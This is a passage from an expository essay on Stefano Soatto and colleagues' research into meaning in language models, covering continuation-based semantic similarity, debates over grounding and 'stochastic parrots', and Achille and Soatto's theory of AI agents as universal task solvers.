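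Two of the researchers, Liu and Soatto (2024), later reversed the idea in *Conjuring Semantic Similarity*, which compares texts by the pictures they lead an image generator to produce. They use Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text. To compare "Snow Leopard" with "Bengal Tiger", they generate a picture from "Snow Leopard" in ten steps. At each step, they also calculate what the model would predict if the text were "Bengal Tiger", and measure how far apart the two predictions are. Then they swap the texts, repeat the process and add the results. The partly finished pictures replace the shared continuations used in the earlier method. They also let people see the difference between the texts, as spots on the animal's coat turn into stripes.

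This method averages 65.4 on the same seven sentence datasets, about the same as Falcon-7B and LLaMA-13B. Many image generators first pass the text through an encoder such as CLIP, which scores 67.0 on those datasets by itself. Liu and Soatto acknowledge that much of the agreement with human ratings could come from the encoder.

Liu and Soatto also checked how much of the encoder's information about single words the pictures retain. On the SimLex-999 dataset, the correlation with human ratings falls from 42.8 to 30.0 for nouns, from 40.6 to 34.0 for adjectives, and from 10.3 to −14.3 for verbs. They conclude that nouns are preserved well and that adjectives and verbs are not, but by these figures adjectives lose the least. The result for verbs is bad, since the model's ordering runs slightly against the human one. They add that pictures may not capture ideas such as "imaginary numbers" or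 "conscience" at all.

### The cost of sampling, and whether vectors would do

Sampling new continuations for every comparison is slow, even though 10 to 20 continuations of 10 to 20 tokens give most of the accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried a shortcut for searching large collections. They picked 20 sentences at random from the dataset, generated one continuation of each, and used those 20 continuations for every comparison. Each sentence then has a fixed list of 20 scores that a computer can store. The correlation on the STS-B validation set fell from 74.7 to 49.4, and doubling the list to 40 raised it only to 53.3. The useful continuations are those that fit at least one of the sentences being compared, and a continuation about a flute player does little to separate two sentences about dogs.

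A method based on a model's internal vectors might need less computation. The poor results of the next-token methods do not rule this out, because those methods used the model's output probabilities, not its vectors. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on artificial sequences for which they could calculate the best possible predictions. In one experiment, a hidden process moved between four states, and each state produced 64 symbols with different probabilities. The best prediction of the next symbol depends only on how probable each state is at the next step. A simple readout recovered those probabilities from the network's vectors with about 91% accuracy. Accuracy was only 60% when the target was the next state in the single most likely sequence of states, which the network did not need for its predictions.

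In another experiment, the vector after the tenth number in a sequence contained that number exactly, the previous nine only roughly, and the summary statistics needed for prediction. So these networks kept what helped them predict and discarded much of the rest. Small networks trained on artificial data differ greatly from language models, but the 2025 version of the paper also found that large language models encode the mix of topics in natural text.

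More recent work suggests that the vectors of generated text are useful too. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares a model's internal vectors with representations from outside the model, checking whether the same items are similar in both. Averaging the vectors over the tokens that the model generated gave better agreement than any single token did, but averaging over the prompt's tokens did not. The results barely changed when the model generated new text. This fits the view that a continuation reveals information that no single position contains, though the method uses vectors where the 2024 paper uses probabilities. In *Following the Autoregressive Nature of LLM Embeddings via Compression and Alignment*, Deng et al. (2025) use conditional distributions to train vectors for texts, and report results comparable to leading models trained on the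 same amount of data. Neither paper repeats the 2024 experiments on newer models.

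## Soatto's answer to the critics and his account of understanding

In May 2023, Soatto and three co-authors found no meaning in a model that had only been pre-trained. A year later, the same four and Matteo Marchi wrote that the "stochastic parrots" charge, that language models cannot represent meaning, was "incorrect once suitable definitions are established".

### Whether pre-training is enough

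The obstacle in 2023 was the end-of-sentence token, after which a model in pre-training has nothing left to predict. Liu and colleagues overcame this by letting the text continue after the sentence. To predict the next sentence well, a model has to use the content of the previous one. That content therefore affects the model's predictions, and researchers can detect this effect without annotations.

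Liu and colleagues do not present this as a retraction. They write that the 2023 definition suits the analysis of control but gives no obvious way to combine meanings. On control, Soatto and colleagues had claimed that some choice of inputs can bring a model to any meaning almost surely.

The verdict on parrots comes from *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, in which Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) mainly ask, partly in jest, whether models have "feelings", defined as internal states that a user cannot infer from the output. They add that they are not suggesting that models are sentient. In passing, they keep both definitions of meaning. For a fine-tuned model, one trained further with human annotations, a meaning is a set of complete sentences that the model maps to the same vector. For a pre-trained model, it is a set of texts, complete or not, that share the same distribution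 of continuations.

The formal part of that paper treats vectors and continuations as two ways to represent the same classes, which is not quite right. The vector holds the model's scores for the next token. Two texts can have the same next-token scores but diverge a few words later, so grouping by continuations can separate texts that grouping by this vector would put together.

A set of texts with the same continuations contains only expressions, so it lacks the link to something outside language that Bender and Koller require for meaning, however well the model sorts texts into such sets. The paper on feelings also limits itself to "minimal definitions pertaining to LLMs" and disclaims any implications for psychology. Definitions restricted in this way can hardly show that the critics were wrong about what they meant by the word.

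The 2024 definition is also very easy to satisfy. Any program that assigns probabilities to text gives every sentence a distribution of continuations, so even a model with random weights or a table of how often each word follows another formally represents meanings. LLaMA differs from them because its sorting agrees fairly well with people's, which experiments showed and no definition could establish. This finding counts against the picture of a parrot that strings forms together without regard to their meaning. But Bender and Koller had already granted that neural networks capture similarity, and the evidence on entailment is weak.

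Soatto is sometimes more modest. In the abstract for his talk *Representation and Control of Meanings in Large Language and World Models*, he asks whether "stochastic parrots" can represent meanings, and whether there are even "definitions and language to tackle these questions". He then says that "we call" the classes of texts with the same continuations "meanings", so the word is a chosen name for those classes.

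Liu and colleagues give one reply in the critics' own terms. They write that communicative intent can be "latent in the expressions used for training", and that the 2023 definition therefore generalizes Bender and Koller's. They do not spell out the argument, but it might go as follows. People who want a window opened may write "Could you open the window?" or "It's stuffy in here". Both tend to be followed by text in which somebody opens a window. A model that predicts such text well will treat the two sentences alike, and so will have grouped them by intent without anyone labelling the intents.

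The 2023 definition recovers part of what Bender and Koller ask for. Their pairs of expressions and intents also group together expressions that share an intent. The 2023 definition allows this grouping and any other, so it is more general in that sense. But the grouping leaves out the intents themselves, so the octopus could learn that two messages are requests for the same thing without learning what a window is.

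In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's outputs need certain kinds of intentions to have literal meaning, and that models cannot plausibly have them. Latent intent would not meet this requirement. On this view, the intentions behind the training text do not help, because they belong to the people who wrote it. They also reject the reply that a model could defer to those people, the way someone who knows little about elms can use the word "elm" and mean what botanists mean by it.

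### Whether meaning needs grounding

In *Do large language models understand the world?*, an essay on Amazon's science site, Trager and Soatto answer the grounding objection directly. They trace it to John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating characters. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

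Trager and Soatto give the example of a sentence that begins "On top of the dresser stood" and could continue with "a photo", "an Oscar statuette" or "an ingot of plutonium". The probabilities of these continuations reflect something about what people keep on dressers. So patterns in text carry information about the world, even for a system that has never seen a dresser.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the probabilities describe what people write about dressers. Most dressers have some dust on them, but writers rarely mention it. They would mention an Oscar statuette because it is rare. Trager and Soatto's claim is still fair, because they say only that the probabilities "might be a good guide".

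They expect a sceptic to reply that words get their meaning from a mapping to objects, and that text does not contain this mapping. They answer by asking how people do the mapping. Somebody who reads about a dresser may imagine it from several angles at once, with vague objects on top, the feel of the wood and perhaps a smell. Probability distributions over sights, textures and smells could describe all of this, so meaning for people may also consist of probabilities over continuations, in a space of many senses. Text would be a projection of that space, as a photograph is a projection of a three-dimensional scene. The projection loses something, but the scene often remains recognizable.

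People can read photographs partly because they have walked around in three-dimensional rooms. Soatto has made a related point about neural radiance fields, which learn from photographs to draw a scene from new angles. Huang (2023), in *Stefano Soatto demystifies large language models as ChatGPT advances*, a student newspaper's report of a lecture at Johns Hopkins, quotes him as saying that they represent "the images on which they are trained, but not the physical scene", unless they are combined with a more broadly trained generative model. A language model is trained on descriptions of many dressers, so it is better placed than a program trained on photographs of one room, but all its information about dressers comes through the same projection.

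Trager and Soatto concede that today's models need not grasp meanings as people do. They claim only that models develop "internal representations with semantic value", an inner language they call "neuralese", whose structure may differ from that of the training language. A person and a model can communicate if they have had similar data and enough shared experience, which for now comes through annotation. Annotators, who supplied the model's meanings in the 2023 account, now help to translate between those meanings and human language.

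Trager and Soatto also argue that nobody observes meanings directly, in people or in models. Any finite number of expressions fits infinitely many meanings, so a listener can never be sure which one a speaker intended. When a student asks what a statement means, a teacher can only rephrase it a few times, which they compare to sampling 10 or 20 continuations. The comparison is loose, because a rephrasing repeats the statement's content while a continuation adds to it. The difficulty of knowing intentions also does not answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who say that models have no intentions of the right kind.

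Soatto's view of sensory data has changed too. In 2023 he and his co-authors argued that it has an advantage over text, because a robot can test whether it sees a chair by trying to sit down. In the paper on feelings, Liu and colleagues reject the view that only interaction with the physical world can lead to the true model of it. They call this view "naive realism" and argue that any model inferred from finite measurements is an abstract construct, just as a language model is. They seem right that no finite data can guarantee a true model, but it doesn't follow that all data are equally good. If the robot tries to sit and falls, its guess about the chair is corrected in a way that text may never provide.

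In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Referential grounding links a representation to the thing itself, such as "dog" to dogs. The others link it to sensory representations, to other words, to what a conversation partner understands, or to entries in a knowledge base. Only referential grounding connects a representation to the world, because the other four connect it to more representations, which also need a link to the world. The 2024 definition links texts to texts, so it does not meet this standard. Trager and Soatto's account of people does not meet it either, because imagined sights and smells are also representations. Giving a model a camera would not be enough to provide referential grounding.

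Coelho Mollo and Millière still think that language models can have referential grounding. On their account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and evolution or learning selected the state for carrying it. Text carries information about the world through the people who wrote it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can talk about it because others have told them about it, and a model likewise gets its information from other people.

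Selection is the harder condition to meet, because pre-training rewards a model only for predicting the next token correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training, in which people rank a model's answers partly by accuracy, which favours internal states that track the facts. They argue that pre-training alone can have the same effect, but only in some contexts. If they are right, Soatto is correct that models can have meaning, but mostly because of the human judgements that his 2023 paper relied on but the 2024 definition left out.

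Others dispute the step from ratings to facts. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper, argues that the internal states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. If the raters share a false belief, training will favour answers that repeat it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that models derive their connection to the world from the raters. In his view, the selection theory gained its credibility from animals that had to feed and flee, and it loses its force for systems selected for adequate language. But *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that understanding does not require representations directed at the world. If so, models could understand even if the critics are right about grounding.

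*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match between a model's internal structure and the structure of the world is not enough to make the model's states about the world, but could be if the model exploits the match and this explains its success at a task. The dresser probabilities are at best a structural match, and Trager and Soatto do not show that a model uses it.

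The 2024 definition also departs from the ordinary idea that a sentence's meaning determines when it is true. "Joan beat Ann at chess" and "Ann lost to Joan at chess" are true in exactly the same circumstances, but the definition gives them different meanings because the next sentence is more likely to be about Joan after the first and about Ann after the second. In practice, sentences that are true in different circumstances can also appear to have the same meaning. "The meeting starts at 9:15" and "The meeting starts at 9:20" cannot both be true of one meeting, yet almost anything that follows one could follow the other. The exact definition would still separate them, because a few continuations mention a quarter past nine, but 20 sampled continuations of each would probably miss these.

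So sentences can have similar continuations without having the same truth conditions, and vice versa. Continuations reflect how people use a sentence, including whom or what the speaker wants to talk about. In that respect, the definition is closer to Bender and Koller's communicative intent than to truth conditions.

### Whether success shows understanding

The critics warn that good answers do not prove understanding. Soatto agrees, but for a different reason. In the 2023 lecture, as Huang reports it, he said that models can understand human reasoning but that an observer cannot tell when a model has learned something. Experiments can only show that it has not. In a later talk, *Emergence and Control of Meanings and Reasoning*, Soatto (2024) connected the question of meaning with the idea that models use memory and computation to work out each new case as it comes, rather than applying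 a fixed rule as in older theories of learning.

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) develop this idea for tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as writing code that must pass certain tests or a proof that a proof checker must accept. A program with no training can solve any such task that has an answer by trying every possible answer until one passes, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the answer's length. Training therefore saves time on these tasks but isn't needed for accuracy.

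A measure of that time has to account for luck, because a program that guesses will sometimes finish early. Suppose the task is to find a particular string of n bits. Trying them all takes up to 2ⁿ steps. A program that guesses the first k bits has only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ strings left to try, but its guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Achille and Soatto therefore divide the number of steps in a successful attempt by the probability of that attempt, and call the result proper time. Both programs then have a proper time of 2ⁿ, which is correct because both search without any information about the string.

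Now let h be a sequence of T steps that solves a new task, and p the probability that an untrained model gives it. Its proper time is T/p. If training on a dataset D raises the probability to p′, the proper time falls to T/p′, and the model finds the solution p′/p times faster:

log₂(speed-up) = log₂ p′ − log₂ p = I(h : D)

I(h : D) is the algorithmic information that the data share with the solution. It is the number of bits by which the data shorten the model's description of the solution. For example, if training raises the solution's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model finds the solution 1,000 times faster and gains about 10 bits.

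Achille and Soatto point out that the equation follows from simple algebra once the measure of time is defined. The equation also doesn't distinguish between kinds of help, since a useful lemma and a memorized answer both raise the probability of a solution. The speed-up can therefore be a sign of insight only when the task is new.

Past data help with a future task only by revealing something about the process that produced both, so training cannot save more bits than the length of the shortest program that describes that process. A complicated world leaves more to learn than a simple one, and human text seems complicated enough to leave a lot. The information that a text shares with an equally long continuation appears to grow as the length to the power of about 0.8, so texts ten times as long share about six times as much.

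The same equation gives the amount a model must have learned to succeed within a given time. Suppose a blind search would take 2⁴⁰ steps. With a budget of 2¹⁰ steps, the model needs 30 bits of information from its training. With 2³⁰ steps it needs only 10 bits, and with 2⁴⁰ it needs none. As developers make models larger and give them more time, the models should at first learn more, because they can store more. Past some point they could learn less and still succeed, because they have time to search instead. Achille and Soatto call this the savant regime. In chess, their example, a search through all possible moves will eventually find the best one, so training only makes the player faster. They suggest penalizing time during training, and note that many developers of reasoning models already do something similar.

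This argument concerns what an ideal solver would need to learn, and Achille and Soatto illustrate it with a sketched curve, not measurements. It shows that a model with unlimited time could succeed without learning, but not that larger models actually learn less. There are reasons to doubt that they do. Pre-training gives a model a great deal of information before it searches for anything, and computing time always costs money in practice.

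Soatto's recent talks put the claim more strongly. At Princeton in February 2026, Soatto's talk *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* described a regime "in which models improve while learning less". For a UCLA talk in April, *LLMs as Maximalistic Models of Computation and the Inversion of Scaling Laws*, Soatto (2026) changed this to "models improve while understanding less". The theory defines learning as information that shortens a search but does not define understanding. The UCLA wording equates the two.

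An example in Achille and Soatto suggests they are different. An animal that must react quickly may do better to memorize how fast a feather falls than to work it out from the laws of physics. The memorized rule saves time but fails in a vacuum, where the laws still hold. Most people would say someone who reasons slowly from the laws understands falling better.

The theory also explains little about understanding language, because its theorems cover only tasks that have a checker, and no checker can confirm that a reader has taken a remark as its author meant it. The 2024 definition of meaning does not take computation time into account, so two models with the same distribution of continuations represent the same meanings even if one needs a thousand times as much computation.

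Mathematics does have checkers, and in late 2026 AI systems settled several major open problems. The proofs alone do not show how much the systems relied on search and how much on insight. No computer could try every text as long as such a proof, so the systems must have drawn on a great deal that they had learned. But estimating how much also requires knowing how much computation they used. Achille and Soatto therefore want to measure intelligence by success per unit of time or compute. If two systems would have been equally slow without training and both prove the same theorem, the one that needed less computation had learned more that was useful for proving it.
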